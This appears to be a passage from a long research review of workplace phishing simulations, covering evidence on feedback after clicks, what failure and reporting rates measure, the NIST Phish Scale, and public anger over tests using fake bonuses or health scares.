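Both bounds are above zero, so even after adjustment, people who had clicked and seen the page were a little more likely to click again. They were also about 0.8 points more likely to report the next fake. Clicking and reporting can rise together because most people who receive a fake do neither.

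Every clicker saw the page, so none of this shows that it did harm. The page might have encouraged more clicking, or the click itself might have strengthened a habit that the page then partly undid.

### Could a harmless mistake make people bolder?

Hydari and colleagues lean towards the view that the whole experience emboldens people. An employee clicks, a friendly page appears and nothing bad happens, so clicking starts to seem safe. This resembles the false sense of security that researchers suspected at the logistics company. A reviewer who approved a planted proposal and found the database intact might likewise conclude that approving is safe.

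Some of the evidence comes from comparing similar and dissimilar lures. The researchers recorded which cues each email used, from a list of authority, urgency, money, curiosity and an apparently internal source. They measured the similarity of two emails by dividing the number of cues they shared by the number that appeared in either. For example, a fake account alert used authority, urgency and an apparently internal source, while a notice about a failed delivery used urgency and curiosity. They share one cue out of four, so their similarity is 0.25.

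A click on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 4.1 percentage points when the two shared no cues, and by 11.1 points when their cues were identical. A lesson about an urgent account alert should help most when the next fake is another one, so this looks like evidence against the lesson's effectiveness.

But a person can also be especially prone to fall for one kind of email. Someone who handles orders all day may click on every fake order confirmation and never on a message about a building pass. The adjustment for lasting differences would account for how prone that person is to click in general, but could easily miss this specific weakness. Similar lures would then fool the same people repeatedly even if no training page had emboldened anyone.

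The design of the page also seemed to matter. Clicking and then seeing a plain page of advice raised the chance of clicking again by 6.2 points. The model predicts a rise of only 1.3 points if the page uses emotional language or simple rules of thumb, and almost none if it also encourages people to report suspicious emails and explains how. Including a marked-up copy of the phishing email, as many training pages do, seemed to make repeat clicking slightly more likely.

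The university did not randomly assign the page designs, so other differences between the campaigns may explain these findings. It used the plainest pages only in its first two campaigns, in the summer of 2016, and introduced emotional language and rules of thumb in November 2018, when many employees had already been through several campaigns. All the emails that led to the newer pages also relied on curiosity, a cue that seemed to be followed by less repeat clicking anyway.

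All six of the university's pages with emotional language or rules of thumb also had a marked-up email, so the estimate of 1.3 points is a prediction about a page that no employee saw.

Randomised trials have not found comparable effects of page design. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference between four ways of framing the message, although many employees in the trial had not read it. Ho and colleagues compared general advice with explanations of the actual email at UC San Diego Health and found nearly identical failure rates. The trials used different wording from the university's, so they do not rule out a benefit from emotional language, but they make it less likely that a marked-up email does much harm.

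The time people spent on the page is another reason to suspect that it emboldened them. A click raised the chance of clicking again by 6.9 percentage points among employees who closed the page within ten seconds or left it open until it timed out, and by 8.0 points among those who spent between 20 and 290 seconds on it. The difference is statistically significant, and we would expect the opposite if reading the page helped.

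It is also only about one percentage point, and the employees chose how long to stay on the page. People who are less confident with computers might both spend longer on it and fall for more emails. Some employees might have spent the time trying to work out whether the page itself was genuine.

Emboldening is a plausible explanation, but nobody has properly tested it by randomly varying what happens to people after they click. The Swiss trial came close, and found that adding a warning to training made almost no difference to how many people submitted details again. This is slight evidence against the idea that a lack of consequences is the problem, although a compulsory course is only a mild consequence and some interviewees thought that failing a test carried little risk. Hydari and colleagues describe their own results only as consistent with emboldening.

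### Telling everyone what the test was

Even a training page that stopped everyone who saw it from clicking in the next campaign would not have prevented most of that campaign's clicks. The university's repeat rates imply that roughly three quarters of the clicks in one campaign came from people who had not clicked in the previous one and so had not seen the page that time.

Dezhi Yin, Matthew Mullarkey, Gert-Jan de Vreede and Moez Limayem tested a different approach in three randomised field experiments, published in *MIS Quarterly* in November 2025. According to the University of South Florida's *Falling for “fake” phishing* (2025), the researchers sent realistic fake emails to thousands of students. Some students got immediate feedback if they clicked, while others got a message several days later that explained the test, whether or not they had fallen for it. They then sent the students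 more fake emails over the following weeks and months.

Sending the follow-up to everyone worked better. Students who received it were better at recognising fakes, and the benefit lasted for months. Yin and his colleagues give two reasons. The message reaches people who avoided this fake but might fall for the next one, and it spares those who clicked from being corrected just when they feel exposed and are most likely to become defensive.

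The experiments do not show how much each reason matters, because the follow-up differed from embedded training in both timing and audience. *Timing of Feedback After Phishing Simulations* (Yin, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference paper on the project, compared the same two options, alone and in combination. The Swiss trial, however, delayed the feedback without widening the audience. It found no clear loss from waiting and perhaps a gain, so both reasons could be right.

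Kumaraguru's group had found the opposite in the laboratory, where embedded training worked better than security notices sent by email. The two results may be compatible, because a security notice gives general advice that people have no particular reason to read that day, whereas a follow-up explains a message they have just received.

The *MIS Quarterly* experiments have some limits as a guide for employers. Students have no manager to worry about and may treat a university email account more casually than staff treat a work account. The university's announcement gives the direction of the results but not their size, so the follow-up could have prevented one click in a hundred or one in five. KnowBe4, a cybersecurity company, paid for some of the research and donated software licences for more than 12,000 users. Mullarkey says the company is already using the findings in its products.

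### Which feedback to choose

The most promising change is to send everyone a short message, a day or a few days after the test, that explains what the fake was and how to recognise it. This is cheap, and randomised experiments support it, but an employer should see the result repeated with staff before expecting much from it.

Moderate evidence, mainly from a single six-week trial, supports telling people that they failed, though the benefit may depend on frequent repetition. The case for adding a long lesson is weak. The case for threats is also weak, because they added little to training and involve managers. A sentence on how to report a suspicious email is worth including because it has no downside, even if its apparent success at the university was a coincidence of timing.

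If reminders are what help, they need not involve deception. Lain and colleagues suggest replacing surprise tests with something like a fire drill, in which employees receive an email openly labelled as a phishing test and practise reporting it. Their trial did not include such a drill, so nobody knows whether it would keep people as alert as a surprise test does.

For people who fail repeatedly, Hydari and colleagues recommend technical safeguards or changes to how the work is done. An employee whose job is to open invoices from strangers will still have to open them, however much training they receive.

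## What does a failure rate measure?

Whatever feedback an organisation gives, it usually judges the result by whether its failure rate falls. That rate depends on the email as well as on the people who receive it. At UC San Diego Health, where the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, Ho and colleagues found much bigger differences between lures:

| Lure | Failure rate |
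|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.82% |
| Problem with a login account | 1.85% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 7.62% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 8.99% |
| Medical document on OneDrive | 9.20% |
| Document to sign on Docusign | 9.63% |
| Building evacuation plan | 10.33% |
| Traffic or parking violation | 18.60% |
| Dress code | 27.65% |
| Vacation policy | 30.80% |

Even emails on related subjects differed widely in how many people they fooled. Benefits enrolment and vacation policy are both about what employees get from their employer, but the email on one fooled four times as many people as the email on the other.

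Suppose an organisation sends 1,000 untrained employees the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June. At the control group's failure rates of 31.0% and 1.6%, about 310 would click in January and 16 in June. The security team could report a 95% reduction even though nobody had learned anything. Sending the emails in the opposite order would have produced about 19 times as many clicks in June as in January.

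Whether an organisation meets an outside standard can also depend on the choice of lure. Only seven of the ten lures would have put the medical centre below the 15% limit in AIG's questionnaire.

### Rating how hard a fake is to spot

An organisation could interpret its failure rate better if it knew how hard each email was to recognise as phishing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to rate this difficulty. A NIST slide presentation on the scale shows click rates from 3.2% to 49.3%.

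The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) gives a method for rating how hard a phishing email is to recognise. The rater first counts the email's cues, which are features such as a spelling mistake, a link that hides its real address, a missing logo or a generic greeting. Fewer cues make the email harder to recognise. There are 23 kinds of cue, and every instance counts, so three spelling mistakes and two grammatical errors add five. An email with up to 8 cues has "few", one with 9 to 14 has "some", and one with 15 or more has "many".

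The rater then judges how well the story fits the recipients, which NIST calls premise alignment. This involves giving 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points for each of five things:

- how closely the email imitates a workplace process
- how relevant it is to the recipients' work
- how well it fits current events, inside or outside the organisation
- how much it makes people worry about the consequences of not clicking
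- how much training or warning they have had about such emails

The rating is the sum of the first four scores minus the fifth, so it can range from −8 to 32. A rating of 10 or below is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or above is strong. The two parts combine as follows:

| Cues | Weak fit | Medium fit | Strong fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
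| Some | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

An email about an overdue invoice might contain ten cues. For a finance department, a rater might give it 8, 8, 2 and 4 points and subtract 2 for training. The total of 20 is a strong fit, which makes the email very difficult. For nurses, who don't handle invoices, the first two scores might be zero, which would reduce the total to 4 and put the same email between moderately and least difficult.

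The scale's cue count is hard to interpret. Dawkins and Jacobs define cues as features that either tempt people to click or alert them to the fraud, so a high count can mean that an email is persuasive or that it is clumsy. Imitating a work process adds a cue, which lowers the difficulty rating, but also improves the fit, which raises it.

Subtracting points for training also makes it harder to tell whether the training worked. Suppose an email has ten cues and its first four fit scores add up to 20. Before any training, it is rated very difficult. After an intensive course, the rater subtracts 8, which lowers the fit to medium and the rating to moderately difficult. If fewer people then click, the organisation might attribute the drop to an easier email, even though the email is identical and the training may have helped. A randomised control group that receives the same email avoids this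 problem.

### A field trial of the scale

Rozema and Davis used the Phish Scale in their trial at the financial technology firm, where they randomly assigned employees to three groups. One group of 6,023 watched lectures and took a quiz, and another of 6,026 did the same and then practised on example emails. A control group of 462 got no training until the trial was over. Everyone in the first two groups was assigned training in advance, whereas embedded training is given only to people who click.

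Within three months of the training, each employee received one of 19 fake emails, which members of the firm's security staff had rated easy, medium or hard. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones.

Training made no clear difference. The control group clicked 9.8% of the time, the lecture group 10.6% and the group with exercises 10.4%. But the control group was small, and a rough calculation puts the effect of training between two percentage points fewer clicks and three and a half points more, so the trial can't rule out a benefit as large as the one at UC San Diego Health.

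The training seemed to help more with hard emails than with easy ones, by over nine percentage points. Rozema and Davis describe the overall interaction between training and difficulty as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The estimate depends on the few untrained employees who received hard emails, probably about 170 people, so a larger trial is needed to confirm it.

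What a failure rate measures also depends on how "hard" is defined. Rozema and Davis present their result as the first large-scale validation of the Phish Scale, but their published ratings do not follow NIST's table. They list the cue count and fit of 18 emails. Only two, a bounced-email notice and a request from the marketing department, are very difficult by NIST's rules, and Rozema and Davis label both "easy". The only two that fall squarely into NIST's least difficult category, both about security vulnerabilities, are labeled "hard".

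The trial therefore confirms that some emails fool twice as many people as others, and perhaps that experienced security staff can tell which ones, but it does not show that NIST's scoring can identify them. Until someone tests the scoring properly, sending the same email to randomly chosen groups at different times is safer than adjusting for difficulty afterwards.

### One pass proves little

Even if every fake were equally hard to spot, a single round would reveal little about which employees are vulnerable. At UC San Diego Health, the share of employees who had clicked at least once grew from 9.7% after one month to 56% after eight. By then, 25.9% had clicked at least twice, 3.5% had clicked at least four times, and one person had clicked on all eight emails.

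If all employees had been equally likely to click on any given email, about 65% would have clicked at least once, and only about 1% would have clicked four or more times. So a small group clicked far more than their share, but most of the people who failed clicked only once or twice.

Someone with a 10% chance of clicking on each simulated phishing email will pass one test 90% of the time and five in a row 59% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who refuses one planted proposal may still approve the next.

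The pattern was similar at the logistics company that Lain and colleagues studied. Employees clicked on only 5.7% of the fakes, but 32% of employees clicked on at least one over 15 months, even though two thirds of employees saw a warning above every fake.

### Clicks that nobody made, and emails that nobody read

Some recorded clicks come from security software, as they did at UC San Diego Health. KnowBe4's *Identify and Address False Positives*, a customer help page, lists badly configured spam filters and mail-filter add-ons among the causes.

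Removing automated clicks from the count can make staff seem to have improved when they haven't. On 4 March 2026, the simulation platform SoSafe began filtering out clicks by Microsoft's link scanner and warned customers that new campaigns might show lower click rates. A customer who compared February with April could easily have attributed any drop to better staff behaviour.

Unread emails lower the failure rate, because people who never opened the email still count as not having clicked. If 1,000 employees receive a simulated phishing email, 600 open it and 90 click, the failure rate is 9%, but 15% of those who opened it clicked.

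The lower figure reasonably estimates the organisation's exposure, because real attackers also write to people who are on holiday. The higher figure comes closer to measuring vigilance, though it leaves out people who were suspicious enough to delete the email unopened. Calculating it also requires knowing who opened the email, which Lain and colleagues had no record of. Rozema and Davis counted an email as opened when a tiny image in it loaded, a method that misses people whose email program blocks images.

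Colleagues also warn each other. If everyone in an office gets the same fake email at once, the first person to notice it may tell the rest, and the failure rate then measures how quickly word spreads. Some of this warning is real protection, because staff could warn each other about a genuine attack too. But it makes the result a poor guide to how each person would have judged the email alone. Tóth and colleagues reduced the problem by sending different emails to different groups, and Lain and colleagues reduced it by sending each person's fake emails in random order and at random times.

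Over time, staff may learn to recognise the tests. Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* describes a 2026 report by Pistachio, a simulation company, on nearly 124,000 users. Pistachio warns that reusing familiar templates can lower click rates without preparing anyone for an unfamiliar attack. An organisation could check for this by occasionally sending an email in a completely new style.

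Finally, some people click out of curiosity and leave when the page asks for a password, so a click does not always lead to harm. At the logistics company, 73% of recorded clicks led to a dangerous action, such as submitting login details or enabling macros. That share probably overstates how often a click leads to harm. For emails with attachments, the company could not see who had merely opened the file, so every recorded click was by definition a dangerous action. The company also did not check passwords, so an employee who typed in a made-up one to see what would happen counted as a victim.

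### Counting the people who raise the alarm

A failure rate also doesn't measure how many employees report the email. One report can let the security team remove the message from all other inboxes, including those of people who would have clicked.

Lain and colleagues tested how well this works by adding a reporting button to the logistics company's email program. About 21,000 employees had the button, including about 6,300 who received no simulated phishing emails. They sent 18,476 reports over 15 months, and the rate of reporting did not fall.

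The reports also came quickly, with about 10% of all reports of a fake email arriving within five minutes of its delivery, 20% within 15 minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker targeted 100 people in a company of 1,000, the company would get between 8 and 25 reports, very probably including one in the first five minutes.

That is a little optimistic by their own counts. The least reported fake drew 832 reports from 14,733 participants and the most reported drew 2,538, or about 6 to 17 reports per 100 people. If employees act independently, the chance that at least one in a group of 100 reports the attack is about 40% to 80% within five minutes and at least 80% within half an hour. If the attacker targets 1,000 people, a report within five minutes is almost certain, so the method works best for large organisations facing mass attacks.

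These estimates come from fakes that arrived at scattered times rather than from a real mass attack. The warnings on two thirds of the fakes may also have prompted some people to report them. But the button did help find real attacks. In the last five months of the trial, employees reported 918 real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked the reports to 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

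Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of the reports at 68%, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. Those figures appear to include the company's own simulated phishing emails, which made up more than half of all reports. Of the 7,191 other emails that employees reported, 3,531 were harmless, 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, and the rest, about 18%, were malicious.

An automatic filter handled most of the reports, so the false alarms were less of a problem than they seem. Security staff had to decide only 689 cases, about one and a half a day, which made it practical for the company to have employees report anything that looked odd. Without the filter, the false alarms might have taken up a lot of the team's time.

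Counting a click simply as a failure also leaves out whether the employee then reported the email. Among untrained employees who took a dangerous action, 6% reported the email immediately afterwards. Someone who clicks and then reports the email may be more useful to the security team than someone who deletes it without telling anyone.

But reports often come too late to prevent the first mistake. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 fakes that were both clicked and reported, and the first report came before the first click for only nine. Scanners may have made some of those early clicks, and if so, employees did better than this suggests. The reporting rate also depends on the lure, just as the failure rate does. The most reported fake at the logistics company drew three times as many reports as the least reported one. An organisation that tracks either rate over time therefore needs to keep its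 emails comparable.

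## What do deceptive tests do to trust and morale?

Even if an organisation keeps its fake emails perfectly comparable, the failure and reporting rates don't measure how staff feel about the test. In August 2024, UC Santa Cruz sent its staff a fake warning about a case of Ebola on campus. Alicia Riley, a sociology professor there who studies deaths from infectious disease, passed by the usual measures, because she worked out that the warning wasn't real and wrote to the IT department. The department replied with the "good news" that she had identified a simulated phishing email. "What kind of sick joke is this?" she said when she described the exchange to Lookout Santa Cruz, a local news site.

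### Tests that caused public anger

The Santa Cruz email went out on a Sunday morning. It claimed that an employee had caught the virus on a trip to South Africa, and it linked to a fake page of advice for people affected by the outbreak, according to ITPro's *How not to conduct cyber awareness training*. UC Santa Cruz had to post a notice the same day, *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024), to assure everyone that there were no cases. On Monday, the head of information security apologised for causing panic and possibly undermining trust in public health messages. He also acknowledged that the story had spread harmful information about South Africa. The IT department had laid off staff within the previous week, though the university said the layoffs were unrelated to the email.

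Most of the other notorious tests promised a reward. On 23 September 2020, Tribune Publishing, which owned the *Chicago Tribune* and eight other American newspapers, sent its staff a test email offering bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000. The company had closed newsrooms, cut pay and put reporters on furlough that year, and the email attributed the bonuses to its success in cutting costs. One reporter wanted the company to fire everyone involved, according to CBS News' *Tribune workers got an email dangling a bonus*. Tribune apologised for the email's "misleading and insensitive" topic. In a joint letter published by the NewsGuild (2020), nine staff unions replied that the apology was not enough, partly because they had learned of it from other news organisations. They also asked the chief executive not to require the follow-up training for people who had clicked.

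Less than three months later, GoDaddy, which registers domain names, sent its employees a phishing test that offered a $650 holiday bonus in a year when the company could not hold its usual party. The Copper Courier, an Arizona news site, reported that about 500 people clicked. Two days later, they got an email saying they had failed the test and would have to retake a security course. GoDaddy had laid off or reassigned hundreds of employees during the pandemic while its customer numbers grew at a record rate. In a statement carried by NDTV, it later apologised for the test, which some employees had found insensitive.

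In April 2021, West Midlands Trains, a British rail company, sent staff a simulated phishing email that thanked them for their work during the pandemic and invited them to click for details of a one-off payment. A worker at the company had died of Covid-19 and many others had fallen ill. According to the staff's union, TSSA, the company said it used "both the promise of thanks and financial reward" to get people to hand over their details. The union counted 2,500 recipients, but Gahir (2021), in *Cynical and shocking*, put the number at more than 400. The union demanded an apology, but Newshub (2021) thought one unlikely because the company had responded that it took cybersecurity very seriously.

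On 16 June 2026, Newfoundland and Labrador Health Services, a Canadian provincial health authority, emailed staff to thank them for their work on a new health information system. The email, a simulated phishing test, offered "one additional paid day off" and asked them to register for it. The nurses' union said its members had worked compulsory overtime and could not get leave before the system's launch. Barry (2026) reported in *These workers thought they were getting an extra day off* that thousands of people received the email, while ITPro's *They risk damaging confidence* put the number in the hundreds. One recipient who clicked wrote to the union that they had cried because somebody seemed to have noticed how hard everyone worked, and that learning the truth "left [me] feeling foolish".

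The interim chief executive, Ron Johnson, apologised the next day and said the authority would investigate whether its own staff or a contractor at Ernst & Young had written the email. The president of another union said he had to tell Johnson what was going on. The nurses' leader said the apology would mean something if the authority credited everyone with the day off (Strickland, 2026, *Unions Want Accountability After Phishing Test by NLHS*).

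Madison Square Garden, the company behind the New York Knicks, ran a similar test in September 2026. The Knicks had just won their first basketball championship since 1973, and an email told employees "your Employee Championship Ring is here" and offered them a choice of two designs. Those who clicked had to attend a cybersecurity class, according to KSAT's *Knicks say using championship rings in an email to fool employees* (2026). The offer was believable because basketball teams often give cheaper versions of the ring to their wider staff. The story came out in October, in the week the players received their rings. CBS News' *MSG says phishing test offering free Knicks championship rings* reported that some fans thought the workers had earned rings too. The company said it was giving more than 275 rings and other pieces of jewellery to players, coaches, employees and others, but TechRadar's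 *New York Knicks slammed after offering employees NBA championship rings* reported that many long-serving arena and office staff would get nothing.

### What the lures had in common

Apart from the Ebola warning, all these emails pretended to reward staff for something they had really done or endured. The employer could have given these rewards, and the people who clicked thought it might. When they learned about the test, they discovered that the thanks were bait as well as that they had made a mistake, whereas a fake parcel notice causes embarrassment only about the mistake.

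The timing made this worse, because staff had usually just gone through something unpleasant, and often their employer was responsible for it. An incident-response consultant told ITPro about a British police force that ran a phishing test a week after announcing a restructuring that would probably involve compulsory redundancies. The test greeted those who failed with "whoops, you've failed this training", and the officers were angry even though the lure was ordinary.

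The employers had reasons to worry about phishing. Hackers had recently used a phished login to break into Madison Square Garden's systems and extort the company. Tribune had fallen for similar attacks, and a breach at GoDaddy had exposed the login details of 28,000 customers. In Newfoundland, a ransomware group had used a stolen password in 2021 to take health information and force some systems offline for months.

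Most of the objections, and most of the apologies, concerned the lure rather than the practice of testing. The leader of the British rail union said that the company "could and should have used any other pretext". Boston 25 News' *Knicks championship ring email used as part of simulated phishing attack* (2026) reports Madison Square Garden's position that reminding employees about security was right but using the ring to do it was wrong. The unions in Newfoundland and at Tribune wanted compensation or relief from training, and neither called publicly for an end to simulations. These cases support limiting what testers may promise more than abandoning tests. They are also an imperfect guide to planted proposals, since a fake request to delete a database does not promise the reviewer a personal benefit such as a day off.

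### Must a test use the lures that criminals use?

Security teams defend provocative lures by arguing that criminals use them. West Midlands Trains told staff that its email was meant to "closely mimic" the daily tactics of criminal organisations, according to The Journal, and GoDaddy and Tribune made the same point. An attacker who knew that Newfoundland's nurses couldn't get leave would have good reason to use an offer of leave as a lure. If an employer's tests avoid pay, leave and illness, staff get no practice with the messages most likely to fool them, and the measured failure rate is too low.

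The error could be large, because failure rates at UC San Diego Health varied widely with the lure. A security team that sent only password resets, which fooled hardly anyone there, might conclude that its staff were almost immune to phishing and see little reason to spend money on technical protection, such as logins that require more than a password. An employer also has to weigh hurt feelings against the damage from a real attack, which in a hospital can affect patients. UC Santa Cruz's *Security Alert* describes a real phishing campaign that compromised more than 300 accounts there within weeks.

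There are two replies to this defence. The first is that an employer owes its staff things that a criminal does not. Analysts at Forrester, a research firm, made this argument about the Tribune email in an article for ZDNET, saying that attackers have no obligation to treat employees with respect and empathy but the employer's security programme does. The second is that every simulation leaves out some of the harm of a real attack. Criminals do send fake bonus offers, and the offers work, but a criminal would also use the stolen password to copy patients' records, and nobody thinks a realistic simulation has to include that. The employer therefore has to ask whether it can leave out the false promise too and still learn what it needs to know.

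The other reply is that it can, because another lure would test the same vigilance. The Forrester analysts suggested lures that ask people to check their vacation balance or log in to a virtual meeting. Results at UC San Diego Health give this some support, since the two most successful lures there were about changes to the vacation policy and the dress code. An email can therefore be very hard to resist without offering a gift.

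A reward can also appear to come from an outsider. Mint's *No, You Aren’t Getting a Bonus. Your Company Is Just Testing You* describes a simulated email about Taylor Swift concert tickets. It disappointed a Canadian designer who had hoped for tickets, but his employer had not pretended to thank him for anything. The lure was weak, however, as KnowBe4, the company that wrote it, said that only 533 of the 17,600 copies sent in a month drew a click, or about 3%.

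An email about the dress code is an imperfect substitute for one about a bonus, because someone who would ignore the first might still click on the second. No other lure can show an employer exactly how many staff would fall for a fake bonus, but it may not need the exact number. If 30% of staff clicked, the sensible response would be to warn everyone about bonus scams and explain how the company announces real bonuses, and the employer could do both without running the test.

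In April 2022, Oregon Health & Science University sent employees a test email offering up to $7,500 in pandemic assistance, with text copied word for word from a real phishing email. In a statement reported by AP (2022), the university said it did this "to ensure no one else fell for the scam", but called the decision a mistake because the original scam was exploitative and the copy felt the same. Hughey (2024) wrote in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* that the Santa Cruz email was also based on a real incident. If the aim was to stop people from falling for a known scam, either university could have sent everyone a clearly labelled copy, which would have warned the people who didn't click as well as those who did.

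A team that stops using lures that make people hopeful or frightened probably loses some information, because such lures may get past people's knowledge of the warning signs when duller ones don't. Some critics of realistic tests claim more than the evidence supports. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4 told ITPro that organisations need not use controversial topics if people learn the telltale signs of a scam. That would follow if people clicked because they didn't know the signs, but Lain and colleagues interviewed employees who had fallen for several fakes and found that they could describe the usual signs quite well. They had clicked because they were busy and not thinking about phishing.

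People also disagree about whether the lures damage confidence in genuine messages. Simon McNalley of Thales, a technology company, warned in ITPro that tests involving pay or leave could do so. A security team wants some of this doubt, since an employee who doubts every unexpected gift is harder to defraud. The doubt does little harm if a real gift card goes unclaimed for a day, but it could do much more if staff ignored a real warning about an infectious disease. That is why the Santa Cruz security chief's admission about public health messages was more serious than an apology for bad taste.

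To reduce this conflict, the Forrester analysts suggested that employers always give certain kinds of news in a particular way, for example by announcing pandemic rules in virtual meetings. Staff can then be suspicious of any email that contains such news and asks them to click, without distrusting everything their employer tells them.

### Are the scandals typical?

We can't tell from news reports how often phishing tests cause this kind of anger. Tribune had run its test on KnowBe4's platform. In *Tribune Publishing apologizes for fake bonus offer in phishing-simulation email*, KnowBe4's chief executive, Sjouwerman (2020), replied that KnowBe4's customers sent more than 10 million simulated phishing tests a month and that things rarely went wrong. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the figure counts emails rather than campaigns or complaints. Still, a handful of notorious emails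 over six years is a tiny fraction of the total.

The scandals are also a biased sample because the staff in Newfoundland, at the rail company and at Tribune had unions to speak for them, and many of the Tribune staff were journalists with an audience on Twitter. Employees with neither a union nor an audience may have been just as annoyed and kept it to themselves. Sarah Fiete told Mint about a test that no newspaper would have covered as a scandal. She had clicked on an emailed offer of a gift card from an employer that really had given out gift cards before. She went to work grumpy and thought the tests "were hurting morale a lot more than they were doing any good".

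Interviews by Lain and colleagues give more detail about one long-running programme. After their trial of training pages, warnings and rewards at a Swiss company, the company invited about 200 participants to talk to the researchers for 20 to 30 minutes during working hours, and 25 accepted. Five of them had avoided all three simulated phishing messages and 20 had fallen for at least two. The researchers promised not to pass on individual answers to the employer.

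Most of the 25 felt positive about the exercises. They said that regular reminders kept them alert, and some were relieved to have made their mistake in a test rather than in a real attack. One reported taking it "sporty", meaning as part of the game. A minority were upset about failing, though one of them said it would make them look more closely at the next email. People disagreed much more about compulsory training and how often to run tests. Some wanted more tests, while others complained that they already had too many appointments and courses.

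These results are encouraging, but they come from people who agreed to be interviewed. Only about one in eight of those invited accepted, and the employees who most resented the tests may well have been among those who declined. Lain and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that participants may have felt under scrutiny, which would make it harder to complain. The company did not invite anyone who had failed exactly once, although most of the people who failed were in that group. One researcher sorted the answers into categories alone, so there was no second reading to compare.

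When the trial ended, the company sent participants an explanation of the study and gave them 60 days to withdraw. Only 14 of more than 4,500 did. This is a weak sign of acceptance, because withdrawing removed a person's data from the research but would not have stopped the company's phishing tests, and some people probably never read the message.

The company had also been running simulations for years, and its staff expected them. Lain and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier studies in which employees disliked the introduction of phishing exercises, felt judged or ashamed when they failed, and got on less well with management as a result. People may get used to the tests. If so, an organisation starting a programme should expect more resentment than the Swiss interviews suggest, at least at first.

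The lures matter here too. The Swiss emails used devices such as urgency and the consequences of not acting, and the one that fooled the most people was about renewing the access rights on a staff badge. The interviews show that a deceptive test does not always cause lasting anger, even among people who have failed it more than once, but they give no reason to think the same employees would have accepted a fake bonus so calmly.

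### Stress, trust and willingness to report

A laboratory experiment described by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, provides more direct evidence of harm. The researchers imitated what happens to employees who click on a simulated phish. They varied the training, from a brief message to a compulsory course, and the punishment, which could include a loss of payment. They found that simulated phishing had training benefits but that some types could damage people's psychological wellbeing.

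Researchers measured this harm in a laboratory, where they could control what happened after the click. Its size at work is harder to estimate. The experiment could understate the stress of failing a real test, because participants may lose a little money but don't have to face a manager the next morning. It could also overstate the stress, because an employee who fails a workplace test may not be punished at all. The finding concerns certain types of simulation, so an organisation has some control over the harm by choosing which type to use.

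An experiment of this kind can't measure lost trust in an employer, because the participants aren't dealing with their own employer. CREST also argues that fear of punishment can cause mistrust and resentment, reduce productivity and stop people from reporting security incidents. This makes sense, because an employee who has just typed a password into a real phishing site may hesitate to report it if their last mistake led to a reprimand. But CREST's claims go well beyond the experimental result about wellbeing.

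Erich Kron of KnowBe4 told IT Brew's *Where a phishing test goes wrong* that badly timed lures, such as bonus offers after layoffs, create resentment and can make employees less willing to report real threats. Others in the industry predict the same. Kron's company sells phishing simulations, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the danger, but he offered no figures.

The available figures on reporting do not show such an effect in ordinary programmes. Reporting held steady at the logistics company. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, people who had clicked on one fake phishing email were slightly more likely to report the next. Neither study compared harsh lures with mild ones, so the question remains open. A security team could test this by randomly assigning harsh or mild lures to departments and then counting reports of real phishing, but it would have to upset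 some staff on purpose.

The evidence that people left their jobs is even weaker. A union leader in Newfoundland told Barry that at least one health-care specialist had decided to leave after the email offering a fake day off, and that others were talking about early retirement. He had good reason to pass this on, and it may be true. But these employees were already exhausted, and some could have retired months before. The email may have prompted a few people to leave without being their main reason.

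Researchers often describe lost trust and productivity as "hidden costs" of phishing simulations. *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources* (Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase but attributes the finding about those two costs to earlier work. Its own contribution is a case study of what it costs an organisation to prepare for a campaign. A single case can't establish what preparation costs elsewhere, and this one does not measure how much trust a campaign destroys.

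Preparation and trust are still connected. Johnson said of the Newfoundland email that the authority had not looked at the scenario through all the "lenses" it should have, and the experts quoted by ITPro recommend consulting human resources, communications staff and senior managers before a campaign starts. Kron suggests having a second person check anything even slightly sensitive. These checks take staff time. An organisation that buys a cheap subscription and lets one technician choose the lures saves that time, but it misses a chance for a colleague to point out that the nurses had been unable to take leave in the run-up to the new system's launch.

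### Practising in the open

Announced drills would avoid most of these problems. Lain and colleagues suggest replacing the current "gotcha" approach with these drills, in which test emails are openly labelled, and moving lessons about phishing to separate sessions. Fire drills have already changed in the same way, from surprise tests to scheduled exercises.

A drill could even use the lures that cause so much trouble in secret tests. The Newfoundland authority could have sent its nurses the same offer of a day off, with a line at the top saying it was an example of a scam and telling them to report it. The nurses would have seen how an attacker might exploit their tiredness, without believing the offer. It might still have annoyed people who badly wanted leave, but it would not have made them feel foolish.

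An announced drill cannot measure ordinary vigilance. It can show whether people know where the reporting button is and how quickly the security team responds, but not how many would have clicked if nobody had warned them. Lain and colleagues accept that surprise tests will be hard to replace, because security chiefs use them for measurement and outside rules often require them. The case for announced drills also rests partly on a reasonable guess that people resent an open reminder less than a trick.

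An organisation could use frequent drills for practice and occasional surprise tests for measurement. That would expose staff to less deception, though it would not excuse cruel lures in the remaining tests. It would also let the security team stop correcting people after every failed test. Ant Davis of Hoxhunt, another company in the industry, advised in IT Brew against anything that appears to punish or name an individual, while Malik recommended publicly praising people who do the right thing. Praise needs care too. Riley had done exactly what the Santa Cruz security team wanted, and the message congratulating her was part of what made her angry.

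## What are staff owed when they are tested without warning?

Even a dull test email about the dress code, with no fake bonus or disease scare, deceives staff who had no chance to refuse. Researchers who want to deceive volunteers normally have to meet strict conditions. Consent requires knowing what one is agreeing to, but a test of ordinary vigilance works only on people who don't know it is happening.

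In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* (2006), Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz describe ethics and accuracy as contradictory requirements. They define an experiment as ethical if it exposes participants to no risk and the participants or their representatives can verify this. They define it as accurate if researchers have no reason to think its success rate is higher or lower than a real attack's.

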